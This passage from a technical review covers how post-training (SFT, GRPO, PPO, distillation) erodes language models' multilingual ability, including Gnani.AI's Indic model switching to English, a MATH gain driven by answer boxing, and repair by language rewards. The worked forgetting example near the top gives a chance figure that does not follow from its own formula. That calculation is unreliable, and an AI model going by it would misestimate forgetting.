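Some of the multilingual loss may come from weaker arithmetic. Half of the score comes from MGSM, so a model that becomes worse at arithmetic in every language will lose multilingual points too. SFT made both Llama and Gemma worse at mathematics, but Gemma's multilingual score barely changed. Qwen's multilingual score fell even though its mathematics held up. Weaker arithmetic could therefore account for part of Llama's loss but doesn't explain the pattern across families. CapTrack also includes 500 English problems from GSM8K, the collection from which MGSM was translated. Comparing each model's losses on the two tests would give a better estimate of how much of the multilingual loss came from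 arithmetic, but CapTrack doesn't discuss that comparison.

Shorter answers are another possible cause. Llama's answers became about a third shorter and included fewer reasoning steps, which could lead to more mistakes on word problems. But Gemma's answers shrank even more, so shorter answers alone don't seem enough to cause a large multilingual loss.

Gemma and Qwen are also evidence that the multilingual score isn't simply a sensitive gauge of general damage, since Gemma lost knowledge without losing much multilingual ability and Qwen did the reverse. Thede and colleagues checked how closely changes in CapTrack's capabilities were correlated. Two thirds of the pairs had correlations weaker than 0.3, on a scale where 1 means that two capabilities always rise and fall together. Most capabilities therefore seem to decline somewhat independently, although the researchers don't single out the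 multilingual score.

Language confusion remains a possible explanation for Llama's decline. If Llama's only problem had been answering in English, its MGSM score should have stayed about the same, because CapTrack can give such answers full marks. MLQA accuracy would then need to have fallen by 58.8% for the average change to be −29.4%. A fall that large is possible on questions whose answers should be in Hindi or Arabic. If MLQA accuracy fell by less, Llama must also have become worse at solving the MGSM problems or at stating its answers in a form the scoring program could read. Publishing the two scores separately, with a count of answers in the wrong language, would largely settle whether language confusion caused the decline.

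The experiment can't explain Gemma's stability either. Thede and colleagues list the families' different and mostly undisclosed earlier post-training as a limitation.

The languages of the new training data are also unreported. Legal, medical and general data had similar overall effects, which suggests that subject matter was not the main cause, but all three collections could have been mostly English.

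### A larger survey, with almost no test of other languages

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* covers many more models than CapTrack, so it might seem a good place to check the ranking. It compares nearly 30 post-trained models with their starting models, counting forgotten answers question by question on 12 benchmarks that it divides into about 100 smaller tests.

Many of the tests are multiple choice, so some apparent forgetting is just a lucky guess followed by an unlucky one. The researchers assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. With $k$ options, there is one lucky guess for every $k-1$ wrong answers. If accuracy is $a_0$ before training and $a_1$ afterwards, the expected share of questions lost by chance is

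$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_0}{k-1}\,(1-a_1)$$

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, and the model gains no new correct answers. The raw forgetting is 10% of the questions. Lucky guesses made up about 6.7% of the answers before training, and 30% of the answers are wrong afterwards, so chance accounts for 2%. The remaining 8% counts as forgetting. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

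The researchers call forgetting moderate when it affects 10% to 20% of questions. Training base models, which have had only pretraining, to follow instructions caused low to moderate forgetting, with peaks in the culture and knowledge categories. The models also gained many correct answers in mathematics. Training base models to reason at length caused similar forgetting and larger gains. When the starting model could already follow instructions and the reasoning dataset was small, training caused little forgetting and few gains.

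Culture also looks like a candidate for the most fragile ability in these results, but the category contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films. The researchers also grouped tests partly by how similarly their scores changed, so the categories are not independent of the results.

The survey can't show where multilingual ability would rank, because it has no test like MGSM or MLQA. The tests that *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* lists under "language" cover topics such as ambiguous pronouns, word order and social situations. Only one, which asks the model to find the error in a translation, clearly involves a second language, so a model could do well in this category and still be unable to solve a word problem in Thai.

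Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which had been trained with GRPO, seemed to have forgotten a great deal in many categories. The researchers read its answers and found that it often failed to follow the prompt's instructions and sometimes wrote random multilingual text. They caution that their measure can count knowledge as forgotten when a model still has it but fails to produce it.

The survey and CapTrack disagree on two broader points. The survey found that larger models generally forgot less, and that SFT and reinforcement learning had similar effects. CapTrack found no consistent effect of size, and less forgetting after DPO and GRPO than after SFT. The survey mostly compared models released by other developers, which differed in their data and amount of training. CapTrack ran its own training and matched the conditions for SFT and DPO in a separate test, so its comparison of those two methods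 is more reliable.

The survey's method of counting individual questions would still be useful for multilingual tests. Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 MGSM problems before training and 282 afterwards, because it has lost 130 correct answers and gained 12. Comparing the answers problem by problem reduces the standard error of the change from about 2.8 percentage points to 2.1. The researchers could also read the 130 lost answers and see how many were in English.

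## An Indic model that began answering in English

CapTrack's combined scores don't show whether Llama became worse at other languages or just answered in the wrong one. A team at the Indian company Gnani.AI counted how often its own model, which has 30 billion parameters and covers English and eight Indian languages, answered in the wrong language. After 40 steps of GRPO, the model was much better at mathematics and at reading comprehension in English. But its F1 on XQuAD-Indic, a translation of the same reading test into Indian languages, fell 53%, from 36.51 to 17.19. The share of its answers on this test that were in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. Raj and colleagues report most of these findings in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, and two companion papers add details.

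### How Gnani.AI built the model

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built from Nemotron 3 Nano, a pretrained mixture-of-experts model from NVIDIA that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. Nemotron's vocabulary was poorly suited to Indian scripts and split an average word in the eight languages (Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu) into 3.5 tokens. The team added 32,000 tokens to the vocabulary, which cut this average to 2.2, and then trained the model to use them.

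Even at this stage, training on Indic languages could damage the model's English. When the team trained the new tokens on Indic text alone, the model scored 50% on HellaSwag, an English test of common sense, compared with 79% for NVIDIA's original. When 10% of the training text was English, it scored 79%.

The team next pretrained the model further on about 1.27 trillion tokens of English and Indic text. This raised its average on the Indic accuracy tests from 41.1% to 46.8% but lowered its average on nine English tests from 70.6% to 68.0%. The team then ran SFT on about 15 million examples, 64% in English and 36% in the Indian languages. The resulting model, the starting point for everything below, answered in the right script 93.5% to 99.1% of the time in one set of tests.

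The team then trained the model with GRPO on mathematics, multiple-choice questions, workplace tasks that required calling software tools, and structured output in JSON. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and an automatic grader scored them. The reward did not depend on the language of the answer. The team left out the KL penalty and used a learning rate ten times the peak rate in SFT. The GRPO run took 763 GPU-hours, compared with about 17,200 for SFT.

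### Gains and losses in the same languages

GRPO raised the model's score on MATH, a collection of competition problems, by 36.07 points to 84.76%. Its F1 on the English version of XQuAD rose by 11.71 points to 78.86. Many Indic scores rose too, as Raj, Maan and colleagues (2026) show in *Indic-Task Gains and Regressions after Reinforcement Learning*:

| Indic test | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Change in points |
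|---|---|---|---|
| XorQA-Indic, questions about English passages (F1) | 16.16 | 44.09 | +27.93 |
| IndicMMLU-Pro, knowledge | 47.07 | 68.88 | +21.81 |
| FLORES-IN, translation (chrF++) | 14.55 | 36.33 | +21.78 |
| IndicIFEval, instructions translated from English | 37.51 | 49.87 | +12.36 |
| MGSM-Indic, arithmetic | 79.60 | 84.60 | +5.00 |
| IFEval-Hindi, instructions in Hindi | 52.71 | 50.59 | −2.12 |
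| IndicIFEval, instructions based on Indic texts | 40.52 | 33.05 | −7.47 |
| IndicQA, questions about Indic passages (F1) | 26.36 | 17.72 | −8.64 |
| XQuAD-Indic, questions about Indic passages (F1) | 36.51 | 17.19 | −19.32 |

(chrF++ measures how many short runs of characters and words a translation shares with a reference translation.)

The model clearly hadn't become worse at every task in Indian languages, and a switch to English explains some of the pattern. Replying in English has little effect on arithmetic and multiple-choice scores, because the answers are numbers or letters. On XQuAD-Indic and IndicQA, an English answer usually scores zero.

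The XorQA-Indic result fits this explanation less well. The test's questions and reference answers are in Indian languages and only its passages are in English, so a model that answered everything in English should have done badly. Raj and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from the test until someone checks how it was built. The starting scores on XorQA-Indic and translation were also very low, so GRPO may have fixed some other fault that affected the scores more than the answer language did. The translation gain is weak evidence that the model still wrote good Hindi, because FLORES-IN includes translation into English.

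XQuAD-Indic comes from *IndicGenBench* (2024), under the name XQuAD-IN. It contains professional translations of XQuAD in twelve Indian languages, four of which were not in Gnani.AI's training data. Those four don't seem to explain the decline, because a separate average over eight languages, probably the trained ones, also fell, from 40.38 to 16.59. The model was fairly weak at answering questions about these passages even before GRPO, since *IndicGenBench* lists averages of 55.7 for GPT-4 and 69.3 for the large version of Google's PaLM 2.

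### Could the model still read Hindi?

Raj and colleagues looked separately at the answers in the right script. Before GRPO, these made up 89.9% of the XQuAD-Indic answers and had an average F1 of 37.69. Afterwards they made up only 5.4%, but their average F1 was 61.19. On IndicQA, their share fell from 86.9% to 24.3% while their average F1 rose from 27.00 to 50.54.

This is evidence against a general collapse in reading, but it doesn't prove that the model had become better at reading Hindi, because the few questions it still answered in Hindi may have been easy. The team also scored the answers again with a method that can find a correct answer inside a longer sentence. That changed the average F1 by at most 0.24 points, so wordy answers weren't the problem. Translating the English answers into the language of the question and then scoring them would be a more direct test.

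Answers in the right script can account for only about 3 of the 17 points that remained after GRPO, since 5.4% of 61.19 is 3.3. Most of the other points probably came from dates, quantities and other answers that look much the same in both languages.

These results make language confusion a more plausible explanation for Llama's loss in CapTrack. If language confusion had been Llama's only problem, its reading score would have had to fall by 58.8%, and the XQuAD-Indic score of Gnani.AI's model fell by nearly that much, 52.9%. The Gnani.AI model's MGSM-Indic score rose by 6.3%, so CapTrack's averaging would give it a multilingual loss of about 23%. A reader who saw only that figure could easily conclude that the model had become worse at reasoning in Indian languages. The comparison with Llama is loose, since Llama lost its points after SFT and on a different reading test.

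### What the rewards left out

Raj and colleagues attribute the switch to English to a gap in the rewards. SFT had taught the model to answer in the user's language, but GRPO never rewarded it for doing so. A valid JSON file or a correct tool call could earn the full reward with no Hindi in it. In other experiments GRPO caused little forgetting on average, but that is weak evidence that a model will keep a habit that isn't rewarded.

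A missing reward would allow the language to drift, but it doesn't explain why the model drifted towards English. To investigate this, the team compared rewards within groups of responses to the same prompt. In 1,148 groups that contained both scripts, answers in Latin script received rewards 0.168 higher than answers in Indic script (95% confidence interval 0.149 to 0.187). The gap was about 0.26 for JSON output, 0.25 for the workplace tasks, 0.10 for multiple choice and practically zero for mathematics.

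With a gap like this, GRPO can make English a little more likely with each update. Suppose half of the responses to a prompt are in English and half in Hindi, and that 60% of the English responses and 43% of the Hindi ones earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is then 0.515 and the standard deviation about 0.5, so the English responses get an average advantage of about +0.17 and the Hindi ones about −0.17.

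The change can also become hard to reverse, because once every response to a prompt is in English, no Hindi response is left that could score higher. In samples from later in training, 1.7% of prompts still had answers in both scripts at step 20, 0.9% at step 30, and none at step 40.

The reward gap is only an association. The answers in a group differ in more than their script, so the Latin-script ones may have received higher rewards because they were more often correct or better formatted. The main estimate also excludes very short answers, because a bare number is little evidence of language choice. Including them shrinks the gap to 0.066 overall and reverses it to −0.082 in mathematics. Only about 80,000 of some 125,800 responses survive in the logs, and most of the usable groups come from early in training. Grading the same answer in both scripts, with any code left unchanged, would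 be a much better test, but the team has not run it.

### Boxes and the gain in mathematics

Much of the model's biggest gain also came from the format of its answers. Language models solving mathematics problems often put the final result in a box, using a command from the typesetting language LaTeX, so that a scoring program can find it. The GRPO reward for mathematics checked for the answer in such a box.

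To see how much this mattered, Raj and colleagues divided the 5,000 MATH problems by whether the model had boxed its answer. (Their scores for this analysis, 51.0% before GRPO and 85.8% after, differ slightly from the ones above.) The starting model boxed its answer on 2,761 problems, or 55.2%, and 2,516 of those answers were correct, or 91.1%. After GRPO it boxed 91.6% of its answers, and about 93% of the boxed ones were correct. If accuracy among boxed answers had stayed exactly the same, the additional boxes would have raised the score by

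$$(0.916 - 0.552) \times 91.1 \approx 33.2 \text{ points}$$

That is about 95% of the total gain of 34.8 points. Another 150 of the starting model's responses had a box only in the reasoning before the final answer. Counting those as boxed answers lowers the share to between 81% and 83%.

Before GRPO, the model may have been unable to solve some of these problems. Of the 2,239 problems without a boxed answer, the scoring program counted only 34 as correct, and the team hasn't regraded the others to see how many contained the right result in another form. But on AIME 2025, a harder competition where the starting model already scored 72.92%, GRPO added only 1.46 points, which suggests that the model's mathematical skill improved much less than its MATH score.

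The reward required a boxed answer but did not require the answer to be in Hindi. Over the same run, boxed answers became nearly universal and Hindi answers nearly disappeared.

### A second run that rewarded the right script

If the rewards caused the switch, different rewards should prevent it. The team therefore went back to the same starting model and trained a second version, which it has not released. It added 3,179 prompts with instructions in Indian languages, about a fifth of the 15,300 prompts in the new mix, and used the reward

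$$R = R_{\text{task}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{lang}} - 0.3\,R_{\text{rep}}$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is the share of the prompt's requirements that the response meets, $R_{\text{lang}}$ is the share of words in the answer that are in the requested script, and $R_{\text{rep}}$ penalizes repeated phrases. (The original formula also has a length term, with a coefficient of zero.) The language term covers only the answer, not the reasoning before it, so the model could reason in English and still get the full reward for a Hindi answer.

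About a tenth of the prompts were in English, with Latin script as the target. The team included them because an earlier attempt, with only Indic data and an Indic reward, had taught the model to answer English questions in Indian scripts. In a small test, the model answered prompts that explicitly named Hindi in the right script 38.4% of the time at first and 90.5% after 20 training steps, but the rate stayed near zero for prompts that only implied the language.

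The second version recovered every Indic score that had fallen in the first:

| Test | Starting model | Released model | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD-Indic (F1) | 36.51 | 17.19 | 50.44 |
| IndicIFEval, instructions based on Indic texts | 40.52 | 33.05 | 60.00 |
| IFEval-Hindi | 52.71 | 50.59 | 72.29 |
| MATH | 48.69 | 84.76 | 86.76 |
| MMLU-Pro | 66.67 | 77.26 | 63.34 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 51.35 | 61.27 | 48.21 |
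| AIME 2025 | 72.92 | 74.38 | 65.42 |

IndicQA also recovered. However, the second version scored 13.92 points lower than the released model on MMLU-Pro and 13.06 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Most of each gap came from the released model's improvement over the starting model, since the second version finished only about 3 points below the starting model on each. On AIME 2025 it declined more, finishing 7.5 points below the starting model. The two GRPO models' averages over the 33 shared scores differ by less than 0.01 points, so the averages don't show these trade-offs.

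This is good evidence that GRPO doesn't have to make a model abandon Indian languages. It is weaker evidence for the language reward, because the team changed several other things at once. The second run used Indic instructions, a penalty for repetition and a different balance of tasks. It also used 8 responses per prompt instead of 16, and a rule that kept tiny differences in reward from causing large updates. The new instructions alone might explain much of the result.

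The model also did not fully regain its language adherence. On XQuAD-Indic, 15.3% of its answers were in English, compared with 91.7% for the released model and 8.7% for the starting model. On the instructions translated from English, 84.6% of its answers were in the right script, down from 95.1% at the start, although it followed the instructions themselves much better.

The reward formula may be part of the reason. Suppose a Hindi prompt has four requirements. A Hindi answer that meets two of them earns 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and an English answer that meets all four earns 1. The model can therefore still earn a higher reward by answering in English when it finds a task much easier in that language. A larger weight on $R_{\text{lang}}$ would change this calculation, but Raj and colleagues did not compare different weights.

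The second version also began making tool calls one at a time. Its scores on tests that require two calls in the same message fell from between 69.5% and 80% to 0.5% or less. When given another turn, it made the missing call in 95 of 96 cases. In its training tasks, one result had always followed each call, so the model had apparently learned to wait for the result before making another call.

### A judge that preferred full sentences

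The team then trained the second version further to write answers that a judge model would rate as more helpful. The judge, built from a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, rates the helpfulness of two responses at a time. After 20 steps, the model had gained 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, about as much as the second version had lost on programming, and 8.8 points on MMLU-Pro. Its F1 on XQuAD-Indic fell from 50.44 to 17.67.

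That is almost the same as the released model's score of 17.19, but the cause seems to have been different. Raj and colleagues found that the model now wrapped its answers in sentences, typically adding 9 to 17 tokens. If the reference answer has three words and the model puts them into a sentence of 15, then $R = 1$ but $P = 0.2$, and F1 drops from 100 to 33. The English XQuAD score fell too, by 38.25 points, so the problem was not specific to Indian languages.

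Wordiness may not explain all of the decline. The team reports that the correct words still appeared in the answers about as often as before. But according to *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, only 1.91% of the XQuAD-Indic answers passed the exact-match rule, which by then accepted a reference answer anywhere inside a longer response. Indian languages often attach case endings to a word inside a sentence, which would stop the exact text from matching, but the papers don't test this explanation.

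Translation got worse because the model answered in the wrong language, the opposite error to the released model's. When the task called for English, the share of output in Latin script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%, and the model often just copied the Indic text. The reward may have encouraged this, because in this version of the training it included a bonus of 0.25 for answering in the same script as the prompt. That bonus favors the wrong script when the task is to translate Hindi into English.

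This round of GRPO used a KL penalty towards its starting model, but the penalty didn't prevent the damage, so it doesn't guarantee protection, at least at the strength used here.

### Repair by distillation

The team repaired most of the damage with distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The judge-trained model was the student and the second version, from before the judge training, was the teacher. The student wrote a response, and at each position the training compared its probabilities for the next token, $p_S$, with the teacher's, $p_T$:

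$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(p_S \,\|\, p_T)$$

The first term penalizes the student for assigning low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, and the second for assigning high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. To reduce computation, the comparison covered only the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. There was no reward for correct answers.

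After 20 steps, the student's F1 on XQuAD-Indic was back up to 47.13, 90% of the way to the teacher's 50.44. By then, it had trained on only about 2,560 of its own responses (128 per step). The prompts were all mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with no reading passages. So little practice on other tasks probably could not have taught it to read in eight languages, so most of its reading ability must have survived the judge training.

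The team also tried merging, averaging the student's weights equally with the teacher's. This recovered 32% of the XQuAD-Indic loss and 66% of the English loss. Distillation recovered 75% of the English loss, so its advantage over merging was much larger in the Indian languages. After distillation, the student kept all of its gain on MMLU-Pro and about three quarters of its gain in programming and mathematics. However, it lost 4.8 points on arithmetic problems in Indian languages, probably because distillation also changes behaviour that doesn't need repair.

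In this experiment, distillation from the original starting model repaired damage caused by the judge. It is an open question whether it would also stop the released model from answering in English.

### One model with several different scores

A 19-point fall on a test with 1,190 questions per language is too large to be explained by the random choice of questions. But the main comparisons use only one training run for each version.

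Differences between evaluations are a bigger concern. Raj and colleagues scored the models in rounds that ran weeks apart, and their records don't include every software version. On instructions based on Indic texts, the released model scored 28.66 in one round, 33.05 in another and 63.88 in a third. The share of its answers in the right script was 5.4% in the first of these rounds and 54.2% in the third. The team has not found the reason. The 7.47-point decline on this test is therefore unreliable, and the model's choice of language evidently depends a great deal on how the test is run.

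An earlier version of the comparison also used the wrong starting model. It showed GRPO raising the AIME 2025 score by 40 points, but the corrected gain is 1.46 points. The team found the mistake from the model's recorded location, because nearly all the scores had looked right.

Gnani.ai's model card on the download page, *gnani-evon-v3.3-30B-A3B* (2026), lists an F1 of 64.59 on XQuAD-IN, nearly four times the 17.19 in the papers. Its translation and XorQA scores are within about 2 points of the papers' scores. The card recommends a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) that tells the model to respond in the language and script of the question. If the card's evaluation used that prompt, a single sentence was enough to correct the problem, and 64.59 would be consistent with the papers' score of 61.19 for answers in the right script. But the card doesn't list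 the prompt used for its XQuAD score.

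## Reasoning models that return to English under reinforcement learning

A reasoning model writes out its working, known as the reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. Developers usually train the trace by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks only the final answer, so a correct answer earns the same reward whether the trace is in Korean or English. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) contrasts this reward, which lets the language of the trace drift, with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, which penalizes a model for straying from the language of the solutions.

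Gnani.AI added a language reward that covered only the answer, so its model could still reason in English. That is fine for users who only want the answer, but a student following a solution, or a teacher looking for the mistake in one, needs the reasoning in a language they can read.

### Arithmetic training in five languages

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) studies reinforcement learning in which both the training problems and the requested reasoning are in a language other than English. The researchers used GPT-4o to translate the GSM8K training problems into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian, then used GRPO to train three small chat models separately in each language, rewarding correct answers. The models were OLMo 2 1B, which was pretrained mostly on English text, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which had more multilingual training.

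To measure the language of a trace, the researchers removed the mathematics and calculated the share of the remaining words written in the target language's script. The table shows this share on translated GSM8K test problems after GRPO. The change in accuracy, in points, is in brackets.

| Language | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.3% (+34.3) | 94.1% (+7.4) | 92.9% (+1.3) |
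| Japanese | 2.3% (+45.4) | 96.4% (+6.6) | 95.8% (+7.5) |
| Korean | 14.3% (+39.9) | 82.4% (+14.5) | 94.3% (+3.5) |
| Thai | 1.4% (+27.2) | 84.1% (+16.3) | 8.3% (+31.7) |
| Ukrainian | 0.3% (+37.8) | 0.3% (+17.1) | 99.3% (+4.9) |

Accuracy rose in all fifteen runs, but OLMo switched to English in every language, even Chinese and Japanese. The researchers call this cross-lingual collapse, in which reasoning returns to the language that dominated pretraining while scores rise.

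In Llama and Qwen, the reported changes in reasoning traces were roughly larger for languages with less pretraining text. The traces changed little in Chinese and Japanese, somewhat more in Korean, and most in Thai and Ukrainian. But Llama stopped reasoning in Ukrainian and mostly kept reasoning in Thai, while Qwen did the opposite, so the amount of text can't fully explain the pattern. Llama's results also show that a model can improve a lot without switching to English, since it gained almost as much in Thai as in Ukrainian.

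Results were similar for larger models. OLMo 2 7B ended with less than 1% of its words in Chinese or Korean, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed above 90% in each. The researchers didn't train the larger models in Thai or Ukrainian, where the smaller Llama and Qwen models had collapsed.

The switch to English can be abrupt. In Llama's Ukrainian run, it happened between about step 100 and step 250, and accuracy jumped over the same steps. In one example, the model got a problem wrong in Ukrainian at step 100 and solved it correctly in English at step 200.

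To find the source of the accuracy gain, the researchers gave OLMo 2 7B the same problems in English and Chinese. Before GRPO, it solved 46.4% in both languages and another 35.8% only in English. After GRPO on Chinese problems, it solved 79.7% in both and 9.9% only in English. Most of the gain was therefore on the kind of problem the model could already solve in English. It had apparently learned to understand Chinese questions and work them out in English, which is useful but is not better reasoning in Chinese. The comparison doesn't measure how well the model could still reason in Chinese if it had to.

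### How English takes over

The mechanism is probably similar to the one in Gnani.AI's model, where English responses received higher rewards on average. Here, English responses would receive higher rewards simply because they are correct more often.

If this explanation is right, harder problems should speed up the switch to English, because they widen the gap between a model's reasoning in English and in its weaker languages. Qwen's Korean training run is consistent with this. After 2,000 steps on Korean GSM8K alone, 94.0% of the words in its traces were Korean. When the researchers mixed in harder problems from SimpleRL-Zoo, the share fell to 14.5%. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the Korean share fell from 86.5% to 2.1%, while accuracy rose from 27.1% to 46.7%.

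The shift to English also extended beyond mathematics. On Korean general-knowledge questions, the model trained with the harder problems wrote 23.4% of its words in Korean, compared with 71.6% for the model trained on GSM8K alone. The model trained with the harder problems was 1.9 points more accurate.

SFT on the same problems did not cause the switch to English. The researchers translated the worked solutions, including those to the harder problems, into Korean and trained Qwen to reproduce them. About 95% of the words in its MATH500 traces were Korean, but it solved only 30.9% of the problems.

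If this explanation is right, a model should also switch less when it rarely samples an English response in the first place. The researchers tested this with Llama in Ukrainian by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of 1.0, only 0.3% of the words ended up in Ukrainian, compared with 81.2% at 0.8.

### What it costs to keep the language

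A more direct remedy is to reward the language itself. The researchers repeated Llama's Ukrainian run with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,w$$

where $w$ is the share of the trace's words that are in Ukrainian. They also tried discarding any response that was at least half English and sampling another, and training on four languages at once. The temperature run is included for comparison.

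| Training | Accuracy on Ukrainian GSM8K | Words in Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| With language reward | 62.5% | 81.6% |
| Discarding mostly English responses | 63.8% | 88.0% |
| Temperature of 0.8 | 65.6% | 81.2% |
| Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English problems | 63.5% | 79.6% |

Models whose reasoning was kept in Ukrainian scored 5 to 9 points lower than those allowed to switch to English. Adding Korean alone to the training problems did not stop the share of reasoning in Ukrainian from falling to zero. With the language reward, Llama still gained 8.7 points over its starting score of 53.8%, about half of the gain from switching to English, and a Ukrainian reader could follow its reasoning.

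The loss of accuracy from a language reward may depend on the model and the training recipe. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of Greek, cites an experiment with another small model in which a language reward restored the right language without reducing accuracy.

### Correct, in the right language, and finished

Accuracy and language can both look good while many answers are still unusable, for example because the correct responses and the ones in the right language are different responses. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, therefore scored every response on three conditions together:

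$$J = C \wedge L \wedge T$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and". $C$ is true if the final answer is correct. $L$ is true if a language detector identifies at least half of the sampled segments of the reasoning as being in the requested language. $T$ is true if the response ends before the limit of 24,576 tokens and doesn't get stuck in a loop. To detect loops, the researchers measured how much each response shrank under file compression, since repetitive text shrinks much more than ordinary text. A response that meets all three conditions counts as delivered.

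Multiplying the three rates doesn't reliably give the share of responses that meet all three conditions. If 80% of responses are correct, 80% are in the right language and 80% are finished, that share could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

The test had 70 competition problems, 30 from AIME 2026 and 40 from the easier AMC 2023, in English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian. Each prompt was entirely in one language and asked the model to reason in that language. The model tried each problem 16 times. A problem counts as solved if at least one try is correct, and as delivered if at least one try meets all three conditions.

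The released Qwen3-4B solved an average of 90.6% of the problems in the five languages other than English, close to its 92.9% in English, but delivered only 35.7%. Nearly all of those were in Chinese and Russian, where it delivered 91.4% and 85.7%. It delivered one of 70 problems in Spanish and none in French or Arabic, because it reasoned in English almost every time in those three languages. On average across the same five languages, Qwen3-8B solved 92.6% and delivered 30.6%.

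Because the answers are numbers, a Spanish speaker would still have got the right result from most of these responses, but the model did not explain the result in Spanish.

Li and colleagues also tested five languages that they never used in training. The 4B model produced no correct solutions written in any of them. It solved 92.9% of the Swedish problems, so it failed there only because it did not write in Swedish. It solved only 54.3% of the Swahili problems, so it was also worse at understanding or solving them.

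The prompts already asked for a specific language, but this did not fix the problem. In a separate test, the released 4B model was given English problems and told to reason in another language. It never used Chinese, Spanish, French or Arabic, and it used Russian 4.2% of the time. An explicit request may correct the language of a short answer, but it had little effect on the language of this model's reasoning.

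### What SFT repaired and what it damaged

Li and colleagues next trained the 4B model on 43,218 long solutions from OpenR1, a public English collection. They left about a sixth in English and used Qwen3-14B to translate the rest into the other five languages. They then trained the resulting model further with two kinds of reinforcement learning. The table shows the results at each stage, again averaged over the five languages other than English.

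| Version of Qwen3-4B | Correct, one try | Reasoning in the requested language | Unfinished | Delivered, one try | Delivered, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 76.2% | 39.8% | 4.7% | 28.6% | 35.7% |
| After multilingual SFT | 61.4% | 99.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% | 84.6% |
| SFT, then reward for correctness only | 60.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 15.4% |
| SFT, then reward including language | 60.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 60.0% | 81.7% |

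SFT almost eliminated reasoning in the wrong language, but the model also became less accurate and often failed to finish its responses. Nearly all of the new unfinished responses ended in loops. In one Arabic response, the model set up the problem correctly and then repeated one sentence 442 times. Loops became more common in all five languages, most of all in Arabic, while in English the share of unfinished responses fell from 6.8% to 3.2%.

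The loss of accuracy came from SFT on these solutions, whatever their language, rather than from training on many languages at once. When Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model on only 9,800 English solutions, accuracy on the English problems fell by 9.2 points, compared with 8.8 points after the multilingual training. Five more copies, each trained on a single other language, lost about as much English accuracy.

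Li and colleagues suspect that SFT overwrote some of Qwen3's earlier mathematical training. The quality of the solutions could also explain the drop in accuracy, since about 18.5% of them end in a wrong answer. But when they filtered out wrong answers before training the 8B model, its accuracy still fell by a similar amount, from 78.1% to 66.0%.

The English-only copy also provides some of the clearest evidence in this experiment that English training can harm other languages. The released model reasoned in Chinese and Russian when asked. After SFT on English alone it still did, but looping rose by 8.0 points in Chinese and 14.9 in Russian. The share of single tries that it delivered fell by 13.1 points in Chinese and 15.1 in Russian, compared with 9.0 in English. In Spanish, French and Arabic, where it continued to reason in English, looping hardly changed. With only 70 problems, the differences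 between these drops could be partly due to chance. Bad translations can't have caused the loops in Chinese and Russian, because this copy wasn't trained on any translations.

### Reinforcement learning with and without a language reward

Li and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for reinforcement learning. PPO works much like GRPO, but it compares each response's reward with the reward a second network predicts, rather than with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. They trained on 16,754 mathematics problems spread across the six languages, with no KL penalty.

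One copy, rewarded only for correct answers, learned to finish its responses but went back to English. The share of responses in which it reasoned in the requested language fell from 99.4% after SFT to 8.7%. It still reasoned in Chinese on 70.0% of the Chinese problems, but it used Russian on only 7.1% of the Russian ones and never reasoned in Spanish, French or Arabic when asked to. The other copy, which was also rewarded for using the requested language, finished just as reliably and kept reasoning in that language.

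Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 60.5% and 60.1%. Switching to English therefore brought no lasting advantage here, whereas it raised accuracy by about 8 points in Llama's Ukrainian run. One reason may be that Qwen3 was first trained on thousands of worked solutions in each language.

It is less obvious why the first copy switched at all, but loops are a plausible explanation. At the start of reinforcement learning, the model failed to finish 21.1% of its responses in the other languages and only 3.2% in English, so switching to English would have quickly earned more reward. By the time the loops disappeared, the model would already have switched. Li and colleagues didn't test this, but it could explain why a model switches to English even when English is no better in the end.

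Fewer loops also reduced token use, because a loop can run until the token limit. After SFT, the model produced 62% as many solutions per token in the other languages as in English, and after reinforcement learning with the language reward, 87% as many. Most of the remaining gap is due to the same text taking more tokens in Russian or Arabic, and adjusting for that raises the figure to 102%.

Even after the repair, the final model's single-try accuracy was 16 percentage points lower than the released model's, although it delivered more than twice as many solutions. It also rarely switched its reasoning language on request. An instruction to reason in Russian worked on 94.2% of responses to English problems after SFT, but on only 9.2% after reinforcement learning with the language reward.

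### Paying for wrong answers

The language reward came in two versions, which the researchers used one after the other. With $C$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\ell$ running from 0 to 1 according to how much of the reasoning is in the requested language, the three rewards in the experiment were

$$R_{\text{corr}} = C, \qquad R_{\text{add}} = 0.7\,C + 0.3\,\ell, \qquad R_{\text{gate}} = C\,(0.7 + 0.3\,\ell)$$

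For an Arabic problem, they work out as follows:

| Response | Correctness only | Added bonus | Gated bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
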